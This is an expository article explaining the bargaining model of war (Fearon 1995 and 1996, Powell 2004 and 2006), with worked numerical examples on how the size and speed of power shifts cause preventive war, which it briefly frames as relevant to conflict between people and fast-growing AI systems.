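# Speed and size of power shifts in bargaining models of war, and what they imply for fast AI growth

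## How the bargaining model explains war, and why it expects peace

The bargaining model of war is a family of game-theoretic models in which two sides want the same thing and either divide it or fight over it. Its modern form goes back to two American political scientists, James Fearon and Robert Powell. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments that know a war will be costly do not settle beforehand. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell traced several apparently different answers to one mechanism, a large and rapid change in the balance of power. Scholars have since applied the model to civil wars, coups and rising great powers, and in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to conflict between people and AI systems.

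Fearon asked whether war could still happen between two sides that reason well and bear the losses of war themselves. He set aside two familiar explanations: leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He thought both mattered, but we can tell how much they add only if we know whether war could happen without them.

### War as a costly lottery

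Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 and can draw the border anywhere. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. In the model, "power" means p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, so the winner gets only 1 − d.

A's war value, the payoff it can expect from fighting, is p(1 − d), and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). If the two sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), each side's war value is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each will therefore refuse any border that leaves it less than 0.4. Both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

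One might expect the range to shrink when one side is much stronger, since the strong side has less reason to compromise. It does not shrink. With d still at 0.2:

| A's chance of winning (p) | A's war value | B's war value | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 |

The two war values always add up to 1 − d, whoever is stronger, because one side or the other must win and the winner collects 1 − d. Peace preserves the whole prize, which leaves d over for the two sides to share. In general the range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. Power decides where the range sits, and the destructiveness of war decides how wide it is. (Readers who come to the model through Goldstein should note a slip there: he uses the same numbers but gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d),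 which here is 0.4 and would leave no range at all.)

In Fearon's own version, A bears a fixed cost c<sub>A</sub> for fighting and B bears c<sub>B</sub>, whoever wins, so the bargaining range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. In his example, two people can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even chances. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Powell's d is equivalent to an expected cost of pd for A and (1 − p)d for B. Fearon's costs are relative to the stakes, so if neither side sees much to gain from winning, c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are large even for a war that would do little damage.

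None of this depends on where the border starts. Say A holds 0.3 of the territory in the evenly matched case. A is dissatisfied, since fighting is worth 0.4 to it. B can fight, which is worth 0.4 to B, or move the border to 0.4 and keep 0.6, so B concedes. Powell shows that in this one-off setting, with both sides fully informed, B always prefers conceding, however large the concession, because B keeps everything that the war would have destroyed. Slantchev (2014) points out in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, that both sides cannot be dissatisfied at once. Their present shares add up to 1 and their war values to less than 1, so at least one of them must already hold more than it could expect from fighting.

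Slantchev also points out that even a side that is certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on its opponent. With p = 1 and d = 0.2, A's war value is 0.8, so B may get as much as 0.2 in a settlement even though it has no chance of winning.

Fearon listed three assumptions behind this result: there is one true probability of victory, neither side enjoys gambling, and the prize is divisible. He thought divisibility was the easiest to doubt in principle but rarely the real obstacle in practice, since princes once bought and sold provinces and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argued that even if a holy site or a throne cannot be split, the two sides can draw lots for it, with A's chance set at p. Their expected shares are then p and 1 − p, which is better for both than the p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d) they expect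 from war. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand the prize over. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a problem of trust, and he treats a taste for gambling the same way.

### Why anyone fights

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, why does war happen? Powell calls this the inefficiency puzzle. A government's expectation of gaining from a war does not explain the war, because it could have gained more from a settlement that its enemy would also have preferred.

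Theorists give two main answers. One is private information. A side may know things about its army or resolve that the other does not, and it has reason to bluff about them to get better terms. If both sides in the example believe they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, each values war at 0.64, and no division of a prize worth 1 can satisfy both. Even when only one side is unsure, it may risk a low offer that the other refuses.

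The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but the deal fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Powell had empirical reasons for wanting this explanation. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and it is hard to believe that the fighters were still learning each other's strength at the end. He also pointed to Britain in 1939, where leaders became more willing to fight as they grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the only problem, one would expect the reverse. This example is not conclusive, since German doubts about British resolve may have played a part, a possibility Powell discusses.

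### Bargaining that never ends

Commitment problems do not arise in a single round of bargaining, because there are no later rounds. Fearon and Powell therefore let the sides bargain over a flow of benefits. In each period, the sides divide a new prize of size 1, such as a year's revenue from the territory. A war ends the bargaining, and the winner takes the whole future flow, less the fraction d.

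The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 received one period from now. If δ = 0.9, a prize of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives in two periods. A prize of 1 every period forever, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10. A patient side has a δ close to 1. In the evenly matched example, war now is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to each side, and an even split forever is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

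The two sides bargain under what international relations scholars call anarchy, meaning only that no court or police force can punish a state for breaking an agreement. Powell compares their situation to a contract dispute. Both parties would rather go to arbitration than pay for a lawsuit, but arbitration is useless if the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway.

Anarchy alone does not cause war, though. If p always stays at 0.5, the even split needs no enforcer, because in every period attacking is worth 4 to either side and keeping the deal is worth 5. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) make the general point that when both sides know the balance of power and neither gains by striking first, a settlement that gives each a share equal to its chance of winning enforces itself.

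The bargain stops enforcing itself when power shifts. Suppose A is the rising side and B the declining side, and both know that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.5 to 0.8 next period and then stay there. After that, war would be worth 0.64 of each period's prize to A, so A will no longer settle for half. B can then keep at most 0.36, which is less than the 0.4 it could have secured by fighting today. Both sides would prefer a lasting even split to war, so A would like to promise to keep accepting half. But B knows that A will have good reason to ask for more once it is stronger.

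A may still be able to keep B from attacking by giving it most or all of today's prize in advance. Between 2004 and 2006, Powell worked out how large and how fast a shift has to be before no such concession can prevent war.

### Prevention, pre-emption and the rate of change

A preventive war is one that the declining side starts to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position. It is easily confused with a pre-emptive war, in which a side attacks because it expects to be attacked at any moment and wants the advantage of striking first. Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), illustrates the difference with two Israeli operations. The 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor (Levy's note gives 1982) was preventive because the danger was years away, while the 1967 attack on Egypt's airfields was pre-emptive.

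Pre-emptive war also involves a commitment problem, which Fearon explains with two gunslingers and no sheriff. Each would rather leave the other alone than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that whichever side strikes first wins with probability 0.7, and that war costs each side 0.1. Each side then needs at least 0.6 of the stakes to be content with peace, and the two shares add up to more than the whole. Fearon doubted that this problem has caused many wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 had strong views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thought a first-strike advantage more likely narrows the bargaining range and makes other causes of war worse. Preventive war doesn't require a first-strike advantage, only a change in p that both sides can foresee.

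The suspicion that rising powers bring war is much older than the bargaining model. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, in *World Politics* (second edition 1968), built a theory of war around the moment when a challenger catches up with the leading state, and he suggested that a rapid rise makes the challenger readier to fight. Levy put more weight on the fears of the state being overtaken. He argued that its motive for preventive war depends on how fast it expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and how likely it is to win now without unbearable losses.

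This literature mostly lacked a worked account of why the two sides could not strike a deal. Fearon asked why the rising side, which does not want to be attacked while it is weak, could not offer enough, now and later, to make an attack not worthwhile. He also asked why, if war is always the worse option, the declining side should expect the other to attack it later. He credited Stephen Van Evera with the fullest earlier treatment and noted that Levy had raised the matter too. Levy had seen that a declining state will put little value on concessions that its rival can probably take back once it is stronger. But this does not establish how much decline is too much, or whether a slow decline is any safer than a quick one.

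Does it matter for peace whether power shifts gradually or in a jump? The answer requires separating the size of a shift from its speed, which everyday talk about "rising powers" often doesn't distinguish. Size is the total change in p. Speed is the change in p within one period, that is, between one chance to renegotiate and the next. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 has the same size whether it happens in a single period or in ten steps of 0.03, but with ten steps the two sides can redraw the border nine times before the rise is complete. Levy lists both quantities, as the rate of decline and the margin of later inferiority, but doesn't explain how they trade off. The same distinction arises in arguments about AI, where people disagree about how smoothly capability will grow and whether power would follow it.

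## 1995 and 1996: Fearon on one sudden shift and on gradual concessions

In Fearon's 1995 article, power shifts once, between one period and the next, whatever the two sides agree on. Such a shift can easily lead to war. In his 1996 model, power depends on the bargain, and a side grows stronger only by taking territory from the other. In that case peace nearly always lasts, though the weaker side may lose everything.

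### One shift that both sides foresee

In the 1995 model, A and B again divide a new prize in every period. A announces its share, x, and B either accepts the rest or goes to war. Fearon treats the announcement as a fait accompli, in which A moves the border and leaves B to decide whether to fight over it. With Fearon's fixed costs, war over the whole flow of prizes is worth p/(1 − δ) − c<sub>A</sub> to A and (1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c<sub>B</sub> to B.

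Both sides know that A's chance of winning is p<sub>1</sub> today and will be p<sub>2</sub>, a higher number, from the next period on. To see whether they fight today, we can start with what happens after the shift. A will then demand p<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ) in every period. This is the most it can take without provoking a war, because it leaves B with exactly what fighting would be worth. (Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the one-off cost into an equivalent loss per period.) Since A cannot bind itself to ask for less, the only concession B can rely on is today's prize. If A gives up all of it, B gets 1 now and the poorer settlement from then on. B attacks if war today is worth more than that. After some rearranging, Fearon's condition for war is

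δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

The left side is the rise in A's power, with the later figure discounted because it comes one period later. The right side is B's cost of fighting, multiplied twice by 1 − δ. The first multiplication spreads the cost over all periods. The second is there because keeping the peace only delays B's loss by one period. Once A is stronger, it will use B's reluctance to fight to extract the same amount in bargaining.

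Let δ be 0.9 and each side's cost of war be 1. The whole flow is worth 10, and war between evenly matched sides is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each, the same as in the earlier example where fighting destroyed a fifth of the prize. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.8. After the rise, A will demand 0.9 in every period and B will get 0.1, a stream worth 0.9 today. Even if B also gets all of today's prize, waiting is worth only 1.9, while attacking is worth 4, so B does better to attack. In the inequality, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, which is far above 0.01.

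Much smaller shifts are enough to cause war. If A's chance will rise to 0.56, waiting is worth 4.06 to B and peace survives. If it will rise to 0.57, waiting is worth 3.97 and B attacks. Two assumptions help to make this threshold so low. One is that A sets all the terms, so after the shift it gets everything the two sides save by not fighting. If B made the offers instead, A would get only its war value, and by the same arithmetic peace would survive a rise to nearly 0.77. The other is that the cost of war is a fixed amount. If δ goes up to 0.99, the flow is worth 100 and a cost of 1 hardly matters, so B attacks to prevent a rise from 0.5 to just 0.51.

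### What the declining side fears

In the example, A never attacks B after growing stronger, because B accepts its demand for 0.9. Fearon argues that a declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, and need not expect a later attack. He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled so much oil that it could have extracted a great deal without fighting.

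The argument also doesn't depend on mistakes about strength or suspicion about motives. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In Fearon's argument, A and B agree exactly about their strength, now and later, and B attacks partly because they agree. B also knows that A dislikes war and is no greedier than any other state. B distrusts A because any state in A's situation would ask for more.

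B has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next period rather than accept A's larger demand, A could not exploit its new strength and B would have no reason to attack today. But B would gain nothing by fighting when the time came. Fearon also suggests that A may want to hand over some of the sources of its new strength, if it can, to avoid an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this.

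Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon reads 1914 more cautiously. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian and German leaders thought this would endanger Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Austria would have had to accept a broken promise once Russia was stronger. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would let Austria's demands on Serbia pass, which doesn't fit well with a plan to fight before it was too late. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war and probably combined with other causes, such as private information.

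### When the bargain itself changes power

Russia's growth came from outside the bargaining, but territory is both something to bargain over and a source of military strength. If B gives up a province to keep the peace, A may use the added strength to demand another. We might expect B to foresee this and refuse to give up anything, which would make war likely.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that this expectation is mostly wrong. The paper circulated as a draft, and Powell still listed it as unpublished ten years later. Fearon kept the rules of the 1995 model, except that A's chance of winning is now a function p(x) of the share x of territory that A held in the previous period. More territory never lowers A's chance, and a side that holds all of it is certain to win.

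A needs one period to turn new land into military strength, so if B fights as soon as A moves the border, it fights at the old odds. If B lets the move stand, A starts the next period stronger. Fearon points out that the length of a period therefore reflects the time a side needs to exploit its gains, as well as the time it takes to answer an offer.

Suppose that B cares only about how much territory it holds. The largest demand it will accept, x<sub>t</sub>, solves

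(1 − p(x<sub>t−1</sub>))/(1 − δ) − c<sub>B</sub> = (1 − x<sub>t</sub>) + δ[(1 − p(x<sub>t</sub>))/(1 − δ) − c<sub>B</sub>]

The left side is the value to B of fighting now, at the odds set by the old border. The right side is the value to B of accepting the demand, which gives it one period of peacefully holding the remaining land, followed by its war value at the new, worse odds. The demand that makes the two sides equal leaves B indifferent between fighting and yielding.

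Fearon proves in Proposition 1 that the game has only one equilibrium in which neither side relies on threats it would not want to carry out. In this equilibrium, A makes exactly this demand in every period, B accepts, and war never happens. The proof has three steps.

- B can always fight next period, so accepting is worth at least the right-hand side of the equation. B therefore has no reason to refuse a demand smaller than x<sub>t</sub>.
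- Since A can always get x<sub>t</sub> accepted, it never has to leave B more than its war value. B cannot hope for anything better later, so it will refuse a demand larger than x<sub>t</sub>.
- A prefers this outcome to war. B gets the same amount either way, and peace saves what both sides would have lost by fighting, so the whole saving goes to A.

Fearon needs p(x) to be continuous so that some demand solves the equation. Continuity means that a small enough change in the border always produces a small change in the odds. B would rather accept a demand of 0, which leaves it everything, than fight, but it would rather fight than accept a demand of 1, unless it is already so weak that it will give up everything. If p(x) is continuous, the value of accepting falls continuously as the demand rises, so at some demand it must equal the value of fighting. That demand may lie below the present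 border, in which case A has to give land back to avoid a war.

### Losing everything in small slices

The simplest case is p(x) = x, where a side with 60 per cent of the territory wins 60 per cent of the time. A's territory then grows by the same amount every period, following x<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>t−1</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)². The increment, c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², is also the quantity on the right of the 1995 inequality. In both models it is how much B will let its position worsen in order to delay the cost of war by one period.

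With δ = 0.9 and c<sub>B</sub> = 1, each slice is 0.01. If the two sides begin with half each, the border moves like this:

| Demands accepted so far | A's share | B's chance of winning | War value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 41 | 1 | 0 | none |

If B fights over the first demand, it gets 4. If it yields, it keeps 0.49 for one period and then has a war value of 3.9, which is worth 3.51 today, so yielding is also worth 4. B is likewise indifferent between fighting and yielding at each of the next 39 demands. Once A holds 0.9, fighting is worth nothing to B, so B has no reason to resist and A can ask for all the rest. (Fearon's formula, applied mechanically, would continue the small demands up to 0.99.) Fearon writes that the weaker state prefers to "go out of business"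 quietly. He calls the process "salami tactics", a term he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling.

B gives up everything without a fight because its disappearance lies 40 periods away, and with δ = 0.9 a prize that far off is worth only about 1.5 per cent of a prize today. The whole stream of shrinking shares is worth 4 to B, the same as war. A's stream is worth 6, compared with 4 from war, so A gains everything that fighting would have destroyed.

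B does concede more slowly because losing land also reduces its future power. If power stayed at 0.5 wherever the border was, A could demand 0.6 of the land at once and B would agree, since it would lose nothing further. When land brings power, B gives up only a tenth as much in the first period. A takes ten periods to reach 0.6 and keeps gaining land after that.

A higher cost of war speeds up the process. With c<sub>B</sub> = 2, the slices double in size and B is eliminated by the sixteenth demand. Greater patience slows the process, so with δ = 0.99 and a cost of 1, A must take 4,900 slices before it can demand the rest.

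B's ruin also depends on A's power to move the border and leave B to accept the change or fight. When p(x) = x, neither side ever prefers war to keeping the present border forever, because it would expect to win no more than it already has and would also suffer losses in the fighting. Fearon conjectures that the border would not move in this case if every change needed the consent of both sides.

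Later work supports the idea that small transfers can succeed where a single large one would fail. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Sonin (2008) studied a stronger party that demands concessions by threatening war and found that a continuous stream of transfers buys peace more effectively than a lump sum. When each extra unit is worth as much to the parties as the last, they can make a self-enforcing agreement even though the transfers shift the balance of power, but this may not be possible when extra units are worth less and less. Fearon's model yields peace even when extra units lose value in this way, so the difficulty must come from how Sonin sets up the threat and the transfers.

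### Offence, defence and stable borders

Whether B loses everything depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. Scholars of international relations speak of offence dominance when territory is easy to attack and take, and defence dominance when it is hard. Fearon defined these loose terms in his model by the slope of p(x) around an even split. In his linear version, p(x) = ½ + b(x − ½), kept between 0 and 1. Defence dominates if b is below 1, and offence if b is above 1. A side holding 30 per cent of the land wins 40 per cent of the time if b = 0.5, but only 10 per cent if b = 2.

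The slope decides whether the border ever comes to rest. A border is stable if B is exactly indifferent between fighting and keeping its present share forever, because A then cannot take any more and does not have to give anything back. In the linear version this happens at

x* = ½ + c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

No such point exists when b = 1, which is why the slicing above did not stop. With δ = 0.9 and a cost of 1, the border ends up at the following places:

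| Slope | A starts with 0.35 | A starts with 0.5 | A starts with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, defence dominance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b = 2, offence dominance | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

When defence dominates, the starting border doesn't affect the final one. At a border of 0.7, A wins with probability 0.6, so war is worth 3 to B, the same as keeping 0.3 forever. If A starts with 0.9, war is worth 2 to B but keeping its 0.1 is worth only 1, so A must give B land until the border falls to 0.7. As B gives up land, its land shrinks faster than its power, so it becomes more willing to fight for the rest.

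When offence dominates, a state that gives up land loses power faster than land, and each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. With b = 2 the balancing point is at 0.4, and a border on either side of it moves further away. If A starts with half, it takes everything in just over twenty periods. If A starts with 0.35, it has to appease B repeatedly, even though A makes all the demands. It ends up with 0.1, which is too little for B to fight for.

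Fearon extended these results, with smooth curves in place of straight lines, from the case where A makes every demand to any bargaining procedure in which both sides can always choose to fight and the border moves in only one direction. If defence dominates, and each side would prefer war to some borders, a peaceful sequence that does not begin at an extreme must end in a central zone where neither side would rather fight than keep the current border. In the linear example with b = 0.5, this zone runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A's right to make every demand affects only where in the zone the border stops, which is the end that suits A best. If offence dominates and the starting point is unequal enough, a peaceful sequence must eliminate or nearly eliminate the weaker side, whatever the procedure.

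Fearon tentatively suggested that periods of offence dominance should leave fewer and larger states, and that existing states should be more likely to break up if nuclear weapons favour defence. He admitted that this stretches a model with only two states.

### Rivers, mountain passes and islands

The peaceful result fails if p(x) jumps. Suppose a river runs along the middle of the territory, at x = 0.5, and each side holds its own bank. A has the better army and would win a war with probability 0.65. If A gained even a small foothold on the far bank, it would win with probability 0.9. As before, δ is 0.9 and war costs each side 1.

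A is dissatisfied because war is worth 5.5 to it and its half of the prize is worth only 5. If the two sides could fix the border at 0.6 forever, A would get 6 and B would get 4, and both would prefer this to war, which is worth only 2.5 to B. But once A is across the river, war is worth nothing to B, so A will demand everything. Yielding would therefore give B at most half the prize for one period, worth 0.5, so B refuses and the two sides fight. A smaller demand would not prevent war, because even the smallest foothold across the river brings the whole jump in power.

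The river causes war only if the border already fails to match the balance of power. If the armies were equal, A would get 4 from fighting and 5 from leaving the border alone, so it would not attack. If A could win from its own bank with a probability above 0.85, B would have so little to gain from resisting that it would yield. War happens in this example only if that probability is between 0.6 and 0.85. Statesmen have long held that an imbalance of power leads to war, and their critics have asked why the weaker side does not make concessions. Fearon answers that the weaker side may lose far more bargaining power than land if it concedes.

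He gives the Golan Heights as an example of such land. In the 1995 article, he discusses the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to promise restraint may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid, though private information also complicated the bargaining.

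The same problem arises when the sides can trade land only in lumps, because every transfer is then a jump. In the offence-dominant case with b = 2, if A holds 0.65 of the land, it would win a war with probability 0.8. A prefers war to the status quo, and war is worth 1 to B. If the smallest parcel is 0.01, yielding one is worth 1.06 to B and peace holds. If the smallest parcel is 0.05, yielding one is worth only 0.3, and B fights. Patience makes the problem worse. With δ = 0.99, B fights even when the smallest parcel is 0.01, because war is worth 19 to B and yielding is worth about 17. Fearon shows that however small the parcels are, sides that care enough about the future will fight whenever one of them is dissatisfied.

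Jumps may also exist mainly in people's beliefs. R. Harrison Wagner, another political scientist, suggested to Fearon that leaders may not think in smooth probabilities. They may believe they have a chance with their present territory but would surely be crushed if they gave up any more.

In Fearon's model, a tiny jump in power can cause war if the sides are patient enough, but Powell later found that small jumps need not cause war when fighting destroys a lasting share of the prize.

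### Gradual concessions and gradual growth

Fearon's continuity condition concerns the effect of a concession on power, so it does not imply that peace is safe whenever a rising side grows smoothly over time. In the 1996 model, A's power changes only when the border moves, so A controls the pace of its own rise. It chooses the fastest pace B will tolerate, which is one percentage point per period in the example with p(x) = x.

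In the 1995 model, A's power rises for reasons outside the bargaining, such as economic growth or an arms programme, and A cannot divide the rise into smaller steps to suit B. Even if p(x) is continuous, outside growth may raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 before the next round of talks, and in that case B will attack for the reasons Fearon gave in 1995. Conversely, two sides whose economies grow at the same rate may still fight over a mountain pass.

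So the 1996 result does not show that a slow rise is safe, which also matters for the writers who have since applied it to bargains between people and AI systems. When growth comes from outside the bargain, the risk of war depends on how fast power shifts relative to what the two sides would lose by fighting.

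## 2004 to 2006: Powell's condition for how large and how fast is too much

In the earlier example of two evenly matched sides, A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and fighting would destroy a fifth of everything still to come. With a discount factor of 0.9, war today is worth 4 to B. After the rise, B can keep at most 0.36 of each prize, and those future shares are worth 3.24 today, so A can prevent an attack by also giving B 0.76 of today's prize. With a discount factor of 0.95, war is worth 8 to B, but waiting is worth only 7.84 even if B gets all of today's prize, so the same rise causes war.

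Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the general rule behind such comparisons, the inefficiency condition. Under this condition, peace fails when power shifts in one period by more than the value the sides would save by not fighting. In 2006 he applied it to preventive war, first strikes and bargaining over strategic territory, the three commitment problems that Fearon had described.

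### What the rising side can promise

Let V = 1/(1 − δ) stand for the value of the whole flow of prizes. At time t the two war values are

W<sub>A</sub>(t) = p<sub>t</sub>(1 − d)V and W<sub>B</sub>(t) = (1 − p<sub>t</sub>)(1 − d)V

Powell calls these minmax payoffs, because each is what a side can guarantee itself whatever the other side does.

B can secure W<sub>B</sub>(t) by attacking now, so A must offer it at least that much to keep the peace. A can offer today's prize, worth at most 1, and a share of the later prizes. But from next period on, A could get W<sub>A</sub>(t+1) by fighting, and B knows that A would break any deal that left it with less. The most B can count on from next period is therefore V − W<sub>A</sub>(t+1), which has to be discounted by one period. B attacks if

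W<sub>B</sub>(t) > 1 + δ[V − W<sub>A</sub>(t+1)]

Today's prize plus the discounted value of all later ones is just V, so 1 + δV = V, and the inequality becomes

W<sub>B</sub>(t) + δW<sub>A</sub>(t+1) > V

What B can seize now and what A will be able to seize next period add up to more than there is to share. Subtracting W<sub>A</sub>(t) from both sides gives the form that Powell uses most:

δW<sub>A</sub>(t+1) − W<sub>A</sub>(t) > V − [W<sub>A</sub>(t) + W<sub>B</sub>(t)]

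The left side is the growth in A's war value over one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the part of the whole that neither party can secure by fighting. In this model the surplus equals dV, the amount a war would destroy.

### One jump

Suppose A's chance of winning rises once, from p to p + Δ, and then stays there. Putting the war values into the condition and dividing by V gives

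(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d

As the sides become more patient and δ approaches 1, this reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, or

Δ > d/(1 − d)

In the first form, Δ(1 − d) is what B gains by fighting now instead of after the shift, and d is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If that share is 10 per cent, a jump of just over 0.11 makes war certain between patient sides. If it is 20 per cent, the jump must exceed 0.25. If it is half, no jump is large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

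If p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, the whole flow is worth 20, and B's war value today is 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2. If A's chance of winning then jumps to 0.6, A's war value will be 9.6, so B can get at most 10.4 from next period on, which is worth 9.88 today. Even if B also gets all of today's prize, its total is 10.88. That is 0.32 less than it can get by fighting, so it attacks. The rise in A's chance of winning that triggers an attack is about 0.28, slightly more than the 0.25 for perfectly patient sides, because today's prize adds to what B gets from peace.

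If A makes the same rise in ten steps of 0.03, its war value grows only from 4.8 to 5.28 in the first period, and it can credibly leave B with as much as 14.98, well above 11.2. Every later step passes the test just as easily. In Powell's earlier model of preventive war, A's chance rises by Δ in each of T periods, and the condition for war contains Δ but not T. The total size of the rise affects the test only through the largest single step.

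If the sides renegotiate twice as often, each step of a steady rise is half as large, while the threshold stays close to d/(1 − d). Any smooth rise will therefore stay below the threshold if they meet often enough. But exceeding the threshold is a sufficient condition for war, not a necessary one, so staying below it does not guarantee peace. In later models, slow shifts can also end in war if they last.

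### Coups, civil wars and legislatures

Powell proved his result for stochastic games, in which the situation can change from one period to the next, depending on chance and what the players did before. A course of play is efficient if it wastes nothing. If an efficient course of play reaches a point where the inefficiency condition holds for one of the players, that player would do better to fight there. So if every efficient course of play reaches such a point, none of them can be an equilibrium.

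The proof uses only the total value available and what each side can secure alone, so the result holds regardless of who makes the offers, in what order, or how the players threaten to punish each other. Powell contrasts this with models that have both a peaceful and a wasteful equilibrium. A theorist using such a model still has to explain why the players end up in the wasteful one, and nobody has a convincing general explanation. When the inefficiency condition holds, there is no peaceful equilibrium, so no such explanation is needed.

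The theorem does not imply that fighting starts at once. If chance plays a part, the condition may hold only in bad years, and conflict breaks out only if a bad year comes. The condition can never hold in a game that stays the same every period, because A's war value does not change, so the left side is negative, and the surplus on the right cannot be negative.

Powell allows for any payoff that a side can lock in through a costly use of power, not just the value of going to war. This lets him show that several models of quite different conflicts work the same way.

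- In a model of coups by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs and a rich elite can seize power cheaply only during a slump. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes for years, but this year they can cut taxes no lower than zero. Good times will probably return next year, and the threat will disappear along with any reason to keep taxes low. The rich therefore strike during the slump.
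- In Fearon's later model of separatist civil war, a usually strong government is sometimes weak for a period. The rebels know that it will probably recover and take back whatever it concedes, so they fight while they can.
- Rui de Figueiredo, a political scientist, modelled a weak party that happens to win office. It expects its opponents to return soon and undo its policies, so it surrounds them with procedures that make them hard to change, although a more flexible policy would serve everyone better.

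Powell compared his condition with the ones these theorists had derived separately. For Fearon's civil war model the two conditions are identical, and for his own model of preventive war they converge as the sides grow more patient. In the other two cases the differences come from side assumptions, such as an economic loss from taxation.

### Striking first

Powell showed in the 2006 article that the gunslingers' problem is a shift in power, even though neither man expects to grow stronger.

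Let A win with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if B does. A will accept a division only if its share is at least (p + f)(1 − d), and B only if its share is at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). These add up to more than 1 when

2f(1 − d) > d

This is the one-jump condition with 2f in place of Δ. If B talks instead of striking, A can strike first, which raises A's chance of winning from p − f to p + f, a rise of 2f within a single round of bargaining. If p = 0.5, f = 0.2 and d = 0.2, A wins with probability 0.3 if B strikes now and 0.7 if B lets A strike. The jump of 0.4 exceeds the threshold of 0.25.

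Economic growth shifts power once and in one direction, but a first-strike advantage threatens both sides in every round. The shift in power from a first-strike advantage happens only because the two sides keep negotiating. Both would prefer an even split to war, but either could expect 0.56 of the prize by breaking the deal and attacking first.

### Jumps of any size, and who sets the terms

In Fearon's model of bargaining over territory, patient sides will fight over a river or a mountain pass even if it brings only a tiny jump in power. Powell attributes the strength of this result partly to the assumption that war has a fixed cost. As the sides become more patient, a fixed cost becomes negligible relative to the total value of future prizes, so avoiding war leaves almost no surplus to compensate for even a small loss of power. If fighting instead destroys a share d of everything to come,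 the loss stays the same relative to that total however patient the sides are. The inefficiency condition then requires a jump of d/(1 − d), and Powell thought an ordinary river was far less likely to bring a jump that large than the tiny one Fearon's version needs.

His appendix shows that this is only half of the correction. Suppose the border runs along a river at 0.5, d is 0.2, δ is 0.9, and A would win from its own bank with probability 0.65. War is worth 0.52 of each prize to A, which is more than the half it holds, so A is dissatisfied. Crossing the river would raise its chance of winning to 0.7, and further land would add nothing. War today is worth 2.8 to B.

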